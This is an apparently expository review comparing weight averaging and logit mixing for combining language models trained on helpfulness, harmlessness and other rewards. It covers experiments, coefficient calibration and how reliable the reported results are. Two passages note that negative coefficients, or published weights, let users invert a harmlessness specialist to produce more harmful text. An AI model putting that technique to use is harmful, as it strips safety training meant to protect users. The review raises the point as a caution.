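Reinforcement learning seems to make models easier to merge than supervised fine-tuning does. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) reports that merging with the TIES method lowered the instruction-following scores of supervised fine-tuned models by 28.7 per cent. For models trained with reinforcement learning, the scores fell by 0.3 per cent with GRPO, 2.5 per cent with PPO and 2.6 per cent with REINFORCE++. These models lost less than 10 per cent of their performance with most merging methods.

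This is encouraging for alignment, where specialists are often trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It is unclear whether the advantage would persist with much longer training. The results from Kozodoi and colleagues are a reason for caution, although they trained their experts with supervised learning. Kim and colleagues leave merging after reinforcement learning for future work.

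### Measuring the gap

A developer can measure how far a merged model is from logit mixing without any further training:

1. Choose a few hundred prompts that weren't used in training, including some on which the specialists are likely to disagree. Generate one response to each with the reference model.
2. Run every specialist and the merged model on the same prompts and responses, and record their logits for each token. Using fixed responses prevents an early difference from changing all the later text.
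3. Mix the specialists' logits with the chosen coefficients. Convert the mixed and merged logits to probabilities, and calculate the KL divergence from the mixture to the merged model at each token.
4. For comparison, calculate the KL divergence from the mixture to each specialist.

In the wasps' nest example, logit mixing gave the three first tokens probabilities of 37.5, 55.6 and 6.9 per cent. If the merged model gave them 60, 33 and 7 per cent, the KL divergence from the mixture to it would be 0.11, compared with 0.26 to the helpfulness model and 1.56 to the harmlessness model. Averaging the weights would approximate the mixture better than either specialist alone, but would still miss much of the intended change. If the merged model were as far from the mixture as the nearest specialist, averaging would approximate the mixture no better than that specialist does.

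The developer should look separately at the tokens where the specialists' predictions differ most, because an average over all tokens could hide a large difference at the point where a response turns into a refusal.

As a further check, one can halve every specialist's weight change from the reference model and repeat the measurement. If the Taylor argument applies, the differences between merged and mixed logits should shrink by a factor of about four. A very different factor would mean the original models are too far apart for the approximation to be reliable.

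Even if the gap is large, the merged model may give better responses, just as averaged classifiers often performed better on shifted images. To find out, the developer has to generate responses with both methods and compare their rewards.

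## Which method gives the better trade-off in experiments?

In most direct comparisons, mixing outputs has earned more reward than averaging weights, but the difference is usually small, and averaging has done better on some tasks. Changing how the specialists are trained has made a larger difference than changing how they are combined. The comparisons mainly use older models (LLaMA, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all from 2023) and short responses.

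### The earliest comparisons

Rewarded soups contains one of the first comparisons. Rame and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of an image-captioning network. One was rewarded for BLEU1, the share of a caption's words that also appear in human-written captions, and the other for ROUGE, which measures how much of the human-written captions the new caption covers. They then averaged either the copies' weights or their predictions, using a range of coefficients.

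Rame and colleagues found that averaging predictions scored better than averaging weights. They called the comparison unfair because running two networks takes twice the compute. The extra compute is a reason to prefer averaging weights, but it doesn't change the result on quality. That result is also fairly credible, since it went against the method they were proposing.

Rame and colleagues had expected the two methods to perform similarly. In their supplement, they extend the Taylor argument from outputs to rewards, but the extension works only if the reward changes smoothly with the outputs. A caption's BLEU1 score doesn't change smoothly, because it jumps whenever a different word becomes the most probable one.

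Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with the chat model Zephyr-7B. They combined its reference version with a DPO-trained version by mixing either the logits, as DeRa does, or the parameters. They varied λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2, and GPT-4 graded the answers to MT-Bench's 160 questions from 1 to 10. Averaging parameters worked, but they reported a performance penalty.

This test left little room for the methods to differ. The two versions of DeRa are identical at λ = 0 and at λ = 1, and the scores at λ = 0.5 were close to the best. Liu and colleagues also treat a difference of 0.14 points between two other Zephyr models (7.37 and 7.23) as very small. The two models they combined differ in how much alignment training they have had, so the test provides little evidence about conflicting objectives.

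### MOD against Rewarded soups

Shi and colleagues ran many more comparisons. For two tasks, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, trained one copy on each reward with PPO, and combined the copies by MOD or by weight interpolation. They then scored responses to 2,000 test prompts.

One task was to summarise Reddit posts, with rewards for quality and faithfulness. Across eleven weightings, from all the weight on one reward to all on the other, MOD generally gave better trade-offs than both Rewarded soups and models retrained for each weighting. The other task was to act as an assistant, with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. MOD clearly beat Rewarded soups on each pair of rewards, but retraining beat MOD on the pair of harmlessness and humour.

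The paper's headline figure is MOD's 12.8 per cent advantage over Rewarded soups when all three assistant models are combined with equal coefficients. MOD earned a weighted reward of 0.44 and Rewarded soups 0.39. The table shows this setting and the nine others that Shi and colleagues tried. The last column gives the weighted reward of the best specialist alone, calculated from the specialists' scores on each reward.

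| Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | MOD | Rewarded soups | Best single specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.35 (humour) |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.27 (harmlessness) |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.05 (humour) |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.81 (humour) |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 (harmlessness) |
| Equal | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 (humour) |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 (humour) |
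| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 (humour) |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 (helpfulness) |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 (helpfulness) |

MOD is ahead in seven settings and Rewarded soups in three, all of which give helpfulness a coefficient of at least 0.4. On average, MOD scores 0.79 and Rewarded soups 0.73. Percentage differences between the methods mean little, because these reward scores have no natural zero. Adding 1 to every reward would leave both methods' responses unchanged but reduce the 12.8 per cent advantage to 3.6 per cent.

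At all ten coefficient settings, Rewarded soups scored higher for helpfulness, while MOD scored higher for harmlessness and humour. With equal coefficients, for example, Rewarded soups scored 0.49 for helpfulness, 0.22 for harmlessness and 0.46 for humour, and MOD scored 0.15, 0.50 and 0.67. No result from either method matched or beat any result from the other on all three rewards, so these results don't establish that one front lies above the other. Some of MOD's advantage may come from which point on the front each method reaches at a given setting.

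The last column shows that, in every setting, one of the three specialists alone gets a higher weighted reward than either method. This doesn't contradict the theory, because logit mixing is supposed to maximise the weighted reward minus the KL penalty, and a specialist may have a much larger penalty than a mixture. We therefore can't judge whether a combination is good from its weighted reward alone.

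The humour scores need particular caution because they come from what Xie and colleagues, who used the same reward model, describe as a small classifier trained to tell jokes from other text. In one example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks what two-factor authentication is and how it helps. The humour specialist only asks the user what they mean. A 50:50 mixture of helpfulness and humour under MOD explains the term and then asks which account the user wants to protect, while the averaged model only explains it. None of the three responses is a joke. This is a single example, but MOD may be preserving a habit of the humour specialist, such as asking questions, that the classifier happens to score highly.

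### Models trained with DPO

Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison with DPO. Starting from Alpaca-7B, they trained one model to prefer the better response in each pair and another to prefer the safer one, using each of four penalties: KL, Jensen–Shannon, and α-divergences with α = 0.3 and 0.5. On 200 prompts, MOD's front generally lay above Rewarded soups'. MODPO, a version of DPO that retrains for each balance of the two objectives, did slightly better than MOD but works only with the KL penalty.

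In a further test, they trained Mistral-7B models for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and combined them with equal coefficients. They stopped training early to test the methods on imperfect specialists. A reward model rated the responses for those three qualities and for correctness and coherence. The table gives the average of the five ratings.

| Penalty | MOD | Rewarded soups | Average of the specialists | Best specialist |
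|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 59.5 | 57.8 | 58.1 | 59.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 59.4 | 57.6 | 57.9 | 58.5 |
| α = 0.3 | 56.0 | 54.4 | 55.9 | 57.2 |
| α = 0.5 | 56.4 | 51.7 | 55.8 | 56.9 |

This is stronger evidence for MOD. It beats the average of the three specialists under every penalty, and the best specialist under two of them. Rewarded soups falls below that average every time, so choosing one of the specialists at random for each prompt would have worked better than averaging their weights.

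Much of the gap between the methods comes from verbosity and complexity, though, which account for about two-thirds of it with the KL penalty. Both were training objectives, so raising them was part of the goal, but a more verbose answer isn't necessarily better. On helpfulness alone, MOD led by 1.4 points with the KL penalty, and the methods tied at α = 0.3.

### Coefficients below zero

The methods differed most clearly when Shi and colleagues extrapolated, giving the safer Alpaca model a negative coefficient to make the output less harmless than the helpfulness model's. Under MOD, the harmlessness score fell steadily from −8.3 with coefficients of (1, 0) to −14.9 with (5, −4), and the text stayed readable. In their printed example, Rewarded soups still gave a readable answer at (2, −1) but only repeated one word from (3, −2) onwards.

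This may be because the factor α(1 − α)/2 in the Taylor argument, which is only 0.125 for a 50:50 mixture, reaches a size of 1 for coefficients of (2, −1) and 3 for (3, −2). If the curvature stayed constant, the gap would be 24 times as large at (3, −2) as in the 50:50 mixture. MOD tolerated coefficients outside the normal range much better, although its error also grows there, as DeRa's garbled answers at λ = 10 showed.

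The result also means that anyone who can run both models can use the one trained for harmlessness to produce more harmful text, without further training.

### A second test of the same methods

Xie and colleagues compared MOD and Rewarded soups again while testing their own method, MAGE. They summarised each front by its hypervolume. For two rewards, one chooses a reference point with low scores on both and draws a rectangle between that point and each result. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

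Percentage differences in hypervolume are comparable only within one experiment, because they depend on the reference point. Suppose the reference point is (0, 0), one model scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 and 3. The rectangles between the reference point and each model's scores have an area of 3 each and overlap in an area of 1, so the hypervolume is 5. Adding a compromise that scores 2 on both raises it to 6, an increase of 20 per cent. If the reference point were (−1, −1), the same compromise would raise the hypervolume from 12 to 13, an increase of only 8 per cent.

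The experiments used Llama-2-7B and the same reward models as Shi and colleagues' assistant and summarisation tasks. Higher numbers are better.

| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Faithful and good summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 6.220 | 8.224 | 2.020 |
| Rewarded soups | 6.053 | 8.538 | 2.048 |
| Retraining with PPO | 5.841 | 8.386 | 2.032 |
| MODPO | 4.739 | 6.789 | 1.980 |
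| Rewards-in-Context | 1.989 | 3.519 | 2.647 |
| Bone Soup | 6.873 | 9.457 | 2.563 |

In Xie and colleagues' experiments, MOD beats Rewarded soups by 2.8 per cent on helpfulness and harmlessness, but loses by 3.8 per cent on helpfulness and humour and by 1.4 per cent on summaries. The average weighted reward gives the same order. Shi and colleagues had found MOD ahead on all three. Xie and colleagues were comparing both methods with their own and had no obvious stake in which of the two did better, so their results are good reason to doubt that MOD's advantage is general.

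Differences in decoding may explain part of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues describe MOD as taking the most probable token at each step, while Xie and colleagues list settings for random sampling. Decoding choices can change results by more than the gap between the methods. On the summarisation task, replacing greedy decoding with beam search raised the hypervolume of one version of MAGE by up to 9.6 per cent.

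The specialists may also have differed. Xie and colleagues report that training for humour was unstable and they often had to stop it early because the KL divergence had grown too large. A weak humour specialist would affect both methods, but perhaps not equally.

Rewards-in-Context is a third approach, in which one trained model takes the desired rewards as part of its prompt. It came last by a wide margin on both assistant tasks, but its hypervolume for summaries was 29 per cent higher than Rewarded soups'. It may suit some tasks, but these results give no reason to expect it to work well in general.

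Bone Soup also averages weights, but it trains each model on a blend of the rewards, with a different reward dominant in each. Its hypervolume is 11 per cent above the better of MOD and Rewarded soups on each assistant task, and 25 per cent above on summaries. These gains are much larger than the differences between MOD and Rewarded soups. The blended rewards may not account for all of the improvement, because Bone Soup also moves the averaged model 10 to 50 per cent further from the reference model. That can increase both the rewards and the KL divergence.

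### Averaged and ensembled value models

MAGE guides a merged language model with one value model per objective. In an unusually direct test, Xie and colleagues kept the language model the same and compared averaging the value models' weights with averaging their outputs.

The experiments used two kinds of value model. The explicit kind is an ordinary value model, trained as a separate network. The implicit kind is the logarithm of the ratio of a specialist's probability for a token to the reference model's. Averaging the outputs of implicit value models is therefore a form of logit mixing. The table gives the hypervolumes, with plain weight averaging in the last column.

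| Task | Value models | No guidance | Averaged outputs | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | Explicit | 6.873 | 7.175 | 7.036 |
| Helpful and harmless | Implicit | 6.873 | 7.118 | 7.022 |
| Helpful and humorous | Explicit | 9.457 | 10.952 | 10.088 |
| Helpful and humorous | Implicit | 9.457 | 9.647 | 9.614 |
| Faithful and good summary | Explicit | 2.563 | 2.582 | 2.501 |
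| Faithful and good summary | Implicit | 2.563 | 2.636 | 2.676 |

Averaging outputs did better in five of the six comparisons. Xie and colleagues conclude that a merged value model closely matches an ensemble, and most of the Pareto fronts are indeed close. The 1.9 per cent loss they cite for merging explicit value models is for helpfulness and harmlessness. The loss for helpfulness and humour is 7.9 per cent.

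The two methods also look more alike because they share a language model that already achieves most of the hypervolume without guidance. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the explicit ensemble added 0.302 to the unguided score, while the merged value model added 0.163. On helpfulness and humour, the ensemble added 1.495 and the merged model added 0.631. Merging lost about half of the gain from explicit guidance. Merging implicit value models lost less on these tasks, and on summaries it did better than ensembling them.

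### How both methods compare with retraining

Rame and colleagues compared Rewarded soups with full fronts of retrained models on three tasks. They used a version of hypervolume that measures the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better:

| Task | Rewarded soups | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news with LLaMA-7B | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Summarising Reddit posts with LLaMA-7B | 1.176 | 1.186 |
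| Captioning images | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Retraining gave better trade-offs than Rewarded soups for news, slightly worse ones for Reddit posts and equal ones for captions. Rewarded soups gave better trade-offs than retraining for an image generator with two aesthetic rewards. For a simulated walking robot, a model retrained to balance speed and caution equally did slightly better than Rewarded soups.

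Retraining does worse than Rewarded soups if users want many different balances, because a developer who has retrained for only a few must give each user the closest available model. Rame and colleagues averaged the reward over all possible preferences and found that retraining needed many more training runs to match Rewarded soups, which used two.

In Xie and colleagues' results, retraining with PPO scores below both MOD and Rewarded soups on helpfulness and harmlessness, and between them on the other two tasks. But its fronts contain five or six points, while theirs contain seven to eleven, and fewer points cover less area even if each is just as good. In the small example above, removing the compromise model cut the hypervolume from 6 to 5 without making either remaining model worse.

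Theory gives some idea of how much averaging weights can lose. In the supplement to "Rewarded soups", Rame and colleagues assume that each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters. If both rewards curve equally sharply in every direction, some average of the specialists is optimal. Suppose instead that the curvatures differ, that the user wants an equal balance, and that each specialist trails the other by the same amount on the reward the other was trained for. If the curvatures differ by up to a factor of two, the best average loses at most 2.8 per cent of that amount. If they differ by up to a factor of ten, it loses at most 17 per cent.

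These bounds assume that the developer finds the best averaging coefficients, which may not be the user's preference coefficients. Xie and colleagues give an example with two parameters, x and y:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). For a 50:50 preference, the true optimum is (2, −0.6), with a weighted reward of −2.6. Averaging the specialists equally gives (2, 0), which scores −3.5, but coefficients of about 0.29 and 0.71 give −2.86. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from using the preference coefficients to average the weights, and a developer could avoid that part by testing several averages on validation prompts.

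Hamidieh and colleagues found that logit mixing also came close to retraining in reward on newer Qwen3 models, but they didn't compare it with weight averaging.

### How reliable are these results?

The PPO experiments on Llama-2-7B in both papers scored responses with the same reward models used to train the specialists. A specialist learns whatever its reward model overrates, so a combination that preserves more of those habits scores higher, whether or not people would prefer its answers. Xie and colleagues did use GPT-4 as an independent judge, but only to compare MAGE with Rewarded soups. The DPO experiments are less prone to this problem because their specialists weren't trained against the reward models that scored them, but each experiment used only 200 prompts.

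More seriously, Shi and colleagues didn't measure how far each combination moved from the reference model. They explain that they couldn't measure greedy MOD's KL divergence directly because it doesn't define a distribution to sample from, and they print sample responses instead. Without that measurement, a higher reward could reflect either a better trade-off or a weaker effective KL penalty. With random sampling, one could estimate the divergence by adding up the log-ratio of the mixture's probability to the reference model's for each token in a response, then averaging the totals over many responses.

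These results are limited evidence about current models because the tested responses were short. Rame and colleagues' LLaMA models generated 16 to 32 tokens, and Xie and colleagues capped responses at 128 tokens for the assistant tasks and 48 for summaries. Models now often generate thousands of tokens, which gives token-level mixing many more chances to go wrong. Longer training could also make the specialists' weights differ more, which would hurt weight averaging. It is unclear which method would be hurt more.

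Khan and colleagues also found that retraining one specialist from a different random seed could noticeably change an averaged model's result. So the gaps of 1 to 4 per cent between MOD and Rewarded soups in Xie and colleagues' table could easily reverse in another training run.

Given these problems, the 12.8 per cent figure isn't a reliable estimate of how much MOD improves on averaging. A modest advantage for mixing outputs is still plausible, because it appeared with captions, chat models, DPO specialists and value models, and in work by researchers who favoured averaging. The advantage with negative coefficients is more convincing, since the difference was large and the theory predicts it. But with ordinary coefficients, a developer can't predict from these experiments which method will win for a given pair of objectives. A fair test would need to include the best single specialist and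 report the KL divergence alongside the rewards.

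## How precisely can a user set the trade-off?

With either method, raising an objective's coefficient usually produces more of that objective, but the coefficient doesn't reliably predict how much more. The size of the effect depends on how strongly the developer trained each specialist and, for averaged weights, on how quickly each reward drops as the weights move away from its specialist's. Developers can correct for some of this variation by calculation and for more of it by testing.

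### Order, amount and range

Control can mean three things:

- Order: raising the coefficient for helpfulness makes the answers more helpful.
- Amount: a 70:30 setting gives the best model for a 70:30 reward, and not the best model for 85:15.
- Range: the settings cover a useful variety of behaviour, without all the change happening between 0.45 and 0.55.

A method can have perfect order and a poor range. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, an answer and a refusal. The helpfulness model answers 90 per cent of the time and the harmlessness model 10 per cent. In a second pair of models, trained harder, the figures are 99.9 and 0.1 per cent. Logit mixing gives these probabilities of answering:

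| Helpfulness coefficient | Milder pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 1.6% |
| 0.4 | 39% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 61% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 90% | 99.9% |

The difference between the two logits changes at a constant rate, but the softmax turns it into an S-shaped curve that is steeper for stronger specialists. Greedy decoding turns both curves into a step at 0.5. Rewards averaged over many prompts change more smoothly because the output switches at different settings for different prompts, but a user with one question may still see an abrupt change.

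Averaged weights can be just as sensitive to the coefficient. Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* that performance can vary sharply with the coefficient even in a plain average of two models, and that a small change in it can lead to qualitatively different behaviour.

### Why equal coefficients can have unequal influence

In logit mixing, a coefficient c on a model trained with penalty β adds c · r/β to the log-probability of a response with reward r. If one model has β = 0.1 and the other β = 0.2, an equal mix (c = 0.5 for each) adds 5r₁ and 2.5r₂. The rewards are therefore weighted 2:1, although the user asked for 1:1.

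To correct this, multiply each preference coefficient by its model's penalty and rescale the results to sum to one:

cᵢ = wᵢβᵢ / (w₁β₁ + … + wₙβₙ)

In the example, the coefficients become 1/3 and 2/3, which multiplies both rewards by 3.33. The mixture is then the optimum for the 50:50 reward with a penalty of 0.15. MOD's rule omits this correction because Shi and colleagues assume that all the models share one β.

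However, the β in a training script may not be a reliable measure of how strong a model's training was. Liu and colleagues trained two summarisers with β = 0.1, one with a reinforcement learning method and one with DPO. When they varied the strength afterwards with DeRa, the reinforcement learning model improved with a weaker penalty and the DPO model with a stronger one. β is even less reliable when training stops early, because the model hasn't reached the optimum for that β.

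A developer can instead measure the strength by drawing several responses to each prompt from the reference model and computing log(πᵢ/π_ref) for each response. The standard deviation of these values among responses to the same prompt, sᵢ, measures how strongly model i favours some responses over others. Setting the coefficients proportional to wᵢ/sᵢ then gives equal preferences roughly equal influence. This also removes differences in the scale of the rewards, which is a mistake if the scale is meaningful. For example, a harmlessness reward may have a wide spread because some responses really are much worse than others.

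### Restoring diluted rewards

Coefficients that sum to one also dilute each reward. If every model has β = 0.1, a specialist applies its own reward at a strength of 10r, an equal mix of two applies each reward at 5r, and an equal mix of five applies each at 2r. Retraining on the weighted average of the rewards dilutes them by the same amount, so the dilution isn't an error in the mixing. But a user who wants five objectives to count equally may not want each at a fifth of its strength.

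Liu and colleagues' formula for several rewards can restore the strength, because its coefficients λ₁ to λₙ may add up to more than one. In logits, it is

z = λ₁z₁ + … + λₙzₙ + (1 − λ₁ − … − λₙ) · z_ref

When two specialists are both at full strength, each has a coefficient of 1 and the reference model has a coefficient of −1. In the wasps' nest example with three complete answers, switching from the equal mix to these coefficients raises the probability of the careful answer from 41 to 54 per cent. The probability of the blunt answer falls from 42 to 33 per cent, and that of the refusal from 17 to 13 per cent.

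Applying five objectives at full strength would require a coefficient of −4 on the reference model. Errors in the models' log-probabilities would also add up at full strength, so a partial correction may work better. For two objectives, coefficients of 0.75 on each objective's model and −0.5 on the reference model restore half of the lost strength.

### Finding the coefficients for averaged weights

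Matching the penalties doesn't calibrate weight interpolation, because the best average also depends on how quickly each reward falls as the parameters move away from its specialist. Xie and colleagues analyse a simple case in which reward i falls by kᵢ times the squared distance. For preference coefficients w and 1 − w, the best coefficient for the first model is

wk₁ / (wk₁ + (1 − w)k₂)

If the second reward falls four times as fast as the first, a 50:50 preference requires averaging coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8. In a real model, the curvature differs between directions and nobody knows it in advance.

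Bone Soup gets around this by changing what the models learn. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, describe the method in full:

1. Choose a dominant share b, such as 0.6. Train one model on 60 per cent helpfulness and 40 per cent harmlessness, and another on the reverse. With more objectives, split the remaining 40 per cent equally among the others.
2. Write each model's shares as a column of a matrix B.
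3. For a user with preference coefficients w, solve Bc = w to find the averaging coefficients, c = B⁻¹w.
4. Average the models' parameters with those coefficients.

To choose b, they try 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in runs a fifth of the usual length and keep the value with the largest hypervolume. For two objectives, the first model's coefficient is (w₁ + b − 1)/(2b − 1), which gives:

| User's preference | Coefficients with b = 0.6 | Coefficients with b = 0.8 |
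|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 60:40 | 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| 80:20 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| 100:0 | 3, −2 | 1.33, −0.33 |

If b = 0.6, a user who wants a 60:40 balance gets a model trained for exactly that, and intermediate settings average two models that are close together. In the earlier two-parameter example, the optimum has a weighted reward of −2.6. Averaging the specialists equally gives −3.5, while averaging the two models trained on mixed rewards gives −2.6006.

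The benefit disappears near the extremes. For a user who cares only about the first reward in that example, the first specialist scores the maximum of 0, while Bone Soup, with coefficients of 3 and −2, scores −0.87. In the simple case with curvatures k₁ and k₂, Xie and colleagues prove that when b = 0.6, Bone Soup beats Rewarded soups for any preference between about 14:86 and 86:14.

The equation in step 3 matters as much as the mixed rewards. If a developer used the preferences directly as averaging coefficients, a user asking for 100:0 would get the 60:40 model, and users could only choose settings between 40:60 and 60:40. Xie and colleagues tested this shortcut on long-form question answering. It did worse than the full method on all three pairs of objectives, and worse than Rewarded soups on one of them.

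A user can also search for good coefficients directly. Agarwal and colleagues merge models, test the result, fit a statistical model to all the results so far, and use that fit to choose the next coefficients. With Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, this gave a larger average hypervolume than random search in 11 of 12 comparisons. The gain was small for a plain average of two models, which has only one coefficient, and often larger for merges with more settings, such as a separate coefficient for each of four blocks of layers.

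These experiments covered instruction following, mathematics and code, but the approach should carry over to alignment rewards. For two objectives, a developer could score about ten settings on validation prompts and let users choose from the measured results. This also works for logit mixing, and it ties each setting to a measured outcome. At equal coefficients, Shi and colleagues' averaged model was more helpful but less harmless than MOD, so the same setting can produce different trade-offs under the two methods.

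### Measuring whether the order is right

In "Merge and Guide", Xie and colleagues use a controllability score to measure how consistently rewards rise with their preference coefficients. The score is the share of pairs of preference settings in which, for every objective, the setting with the higher coefficient also earns the higher average reward. With two objectives and coefficients in steps of 0.1, there are 11 settings and 55 pairs, so a score of 0.982 means that one pair fails this test.

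The last four rows of the table use value models to guide a language model made with Bone Soup.

| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Faithful and good summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Rewarded soups | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.691 | 0.745 | 0.836 |
| Explicit value models, ensembled | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.945 |
| Explicit value models, merged | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
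| Implicit value models, ensembled | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| Implicit value models, merged | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

MOD and Rewarded soups keep the order much better than Rewards-in-Context, which states the desired rewards in the prompt. Xie and colleagues attribute its low scores to language models' difficulty with small numerical differences in a prompt.

Merged value models followed the preferences as well as ensembled ones in three comparisons and better in the other three. The advantage amounts to one or two more correctly ordered pairs out of 55, though Xie and colleagues call it strong and consistent. MOD, which mixes outputs, followed the preferences better than Rewarded soups, which averages weights. On summaries, MOD has one pair out of order and Rewarded soups has five.

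Scores also vary between experiments. In "Bone Soups", Rewarded soups scored 0.84 for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 1.000 in a later experiment, but it had a perfect score on summaries. MOD scored 1.00 on all three tasks. Together, the two papers slightly favour mixing outputs for whole language models and merging weights for value models.

The value-model result fits poorly with the claim that acting on outputs gives better control. Xie and colleagues themselves argue that guidance during decoding is more direct, because a parameter change has to pass through a long, complex computation before it affects the text. Shi and colleagues also say MOD offers more precise control.

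Xie and colleagues hypothesize that merging nevertheless did well because of what they call early fusion, in which a merged value model forms one coherent internal representation of how to balance the objectives and so responds gradually to a change in coefficients. An ensemble combines finished scores from models that may have learned to score text in different ways, which could produce conflicting signals. They don't test this explanation. One reason to doubt it is that for any fixed piece of text, an ensemble's combined score changes linearly with the coefficients, while a merged network's score doesn't have to. Any irregularity in the ensemble must arise as different tokens lead to different continuations, which also happens with a merged value model.

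A perfect score doesn't show how much the results change or over what range. Both columns in this section's first table would score 1.000, although the stronger pair changes mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. A perfect score also doesn't mean that every setting is useful. On summaries, only 7 of Rewarded soups' 11 settings lay on its Pareto front, compared with 10 for MOD. A user would have no reason to choose Rewarded soups' other four.

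The order also depends on the judge. When GPT-4 replaced the reward models as judge, the results for both MAGE and Rewarded soups still followed the preferences overall but no longer moved in the right direction at every step.

Even an optimal method can get the order wrong. Suppose a developer could mix complete responses exactly, with a common β. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount changes the average of reward 1 at a rate of

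(Var(r₁) − Cov(r₁, r₂)) / β

where the variance and covariance are over the mixture's responses. If the objectives conflict, the covariance is negative and reward 1 rises, as the user expects. But suppose both rewards favour thorough answers and r₂ is always twice r₁. The rate is then −Var(r₁)/β, so raising the coefficient for reward 1 lowers reward 1. The user has replaced a strong incentive for thoroughness with a weak one. Only the difference between the two average rewards, r₁ minus r₂, is certain not to fall.

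### Going beyond the models' range

Extrapolation widens the range of trade-offs, but it degrades the text if taken too far. Liu and colleagues used DeRa on a version of PaLM 2 trained to turn a list of arguments into prose without adding claims. In their example, the text at λ = 0.011 contained an unsupported claim. At λ = 2, it kept to the arguments and read naturally. At λ = 5, it copied the arguments word for word and included stray characters. The useful range will vary with the model and task, so developers have to find its limit by testing.

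Quality can fall well before the text becomes incoherent. In the toy task that rewarded summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, a higher λ raised the reward, but PaLM 2 rated the summaries worse. The same happened with the retrained models, so mixing wasn't the cause. Adjusting λ changes the reward, which may be a poor measure of what the user wants.

Shi and colleagues' test of negative coefficients shows how uneven control becomes outside the normal range. The table gives the change in MOD's scores each time the helpfulness coefficient rose by 1 and the harmlessness coefficient fell by 1:

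| Change of coefficients | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| From (1, 0) to (2, −1) | +0.17 | −3.70 |
| From (2, −1) to (3, −2) | +1.14 | −1.51 |
| From (3, −2) to (4, −3) | +0.09 | −0.31 |
| From (4, −3) to (5, −4) | −1.19 | −1.10 |

Harmlessness falls at every step, but more than half of the decline comes in the first step. Helpfulness rises for three steps and then drops, even though its coefficient keeps increasing. Control is still far better than with averaged weights, which soon produce only repetition.

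Bone Soup can average weights with the same coefficients, 3 and −2, because its models are closer together. If models trained on 60:40 and 40:60 rewards end up a fifth as far apart as the pure specialists, the squared distance between them is 1/25 as large. If curvature is also constant, the gap between averaging weights and mixing outputs at (3, −2) is about the same size as for a 50:50 average of the specialists. Whether averaging is safe therefore depends on the distance between the models as well as on the coefficients.

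Users who can strengthen safety training by adjusting a coefficient can also weaken it, as the negative coefficients show. A company that runs the models itself can limit the settings it offers, but not once it has published the weights of both models, as many developers of open models have. Even on the company's own servers, a minimum harmlessness coefficient doesn't guarantee a minimum level of harmlessness, so the company needs to test the behaviour at the lowest setting it allows.

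### Changing the coefficients per user, prompt or token

Both methods can use the simplest arrangement, which applies one setting per user to every prompt, but the best averaging coefficients may differ between prompts even if the user's preferences stay the same. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) gives the example of a user who values helpfulness and harmlessness equally. Almost any answer to a safe prompt is harmless, so a higher helpfulness coefficient can improve the result, while a risky prompt needs a higher harmlessness coefficient.

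*Evolutionary Soups* tries many averaging coefficients on each prompt and keeps those with the highest weighted reward. Across three datasets, it finds that using preferences directly as coefficients is rarely optimal. Because the search uses the rewards to select coefficients, its results are an upper limit on what choosing one set per prompt could achieve. A practical system would have to predict good coefficients from the prompt alone.

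In theory, logit mixing doesn't need this adjustment, because its formula gives the optimum for each prompt separately. If all the likely answers to a prompt are about equally harmless, the harmlessness reward barely changes their relative probabilities, which then depend mostly on helpfulness. In practice, the specialist models aren't exactly optimal, so adjusting the coefficients for each prompt could still help.

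Output mixing also makes it practical to change the coefficients mid-response, whereas weight interpolation would need a new averaged model for each change. *MATO* (2026) describes a method that optimises its coefficients during decoding, guided by estimated rewards for the unfinished text. In one example with equal preferences for informative and concise writing, the two estimated rewards rose together. In another, with preferences of 0.2 for evidence and 0.8 for implications, the estimate for implications was soon higher and stayed higher.

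Unlike a fixed setting, such feedback could correct a poorly calibrated coefficient as the response develops. But the two examples track the same estimates that the method optimises, so they are weak evidence that the finished text has the right balance. If the coefficients of a logit mixture change from token to token, the result is no longer the optimum for any one weighted sum of the original rewards, even with perfect specialists.

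## Which models can be combined, and what does it cost to run them?

Weight interpolation requires models with the same architecture and a common starting point. Logit mixing requires only a shared vocabulary, and some recent methods work without one. Mixing K models of equal size takes K times the computation for every token, while a merged model takes no more than a single specialist. Merging also uses less memory, but it can lose that advantage when each specialist is a full set of parameters and users want many different balances between objectives at once. With low-rank adapters as the specialists, merging keeps the advantage for any number of balances.

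### Matching parameters or matching tokens

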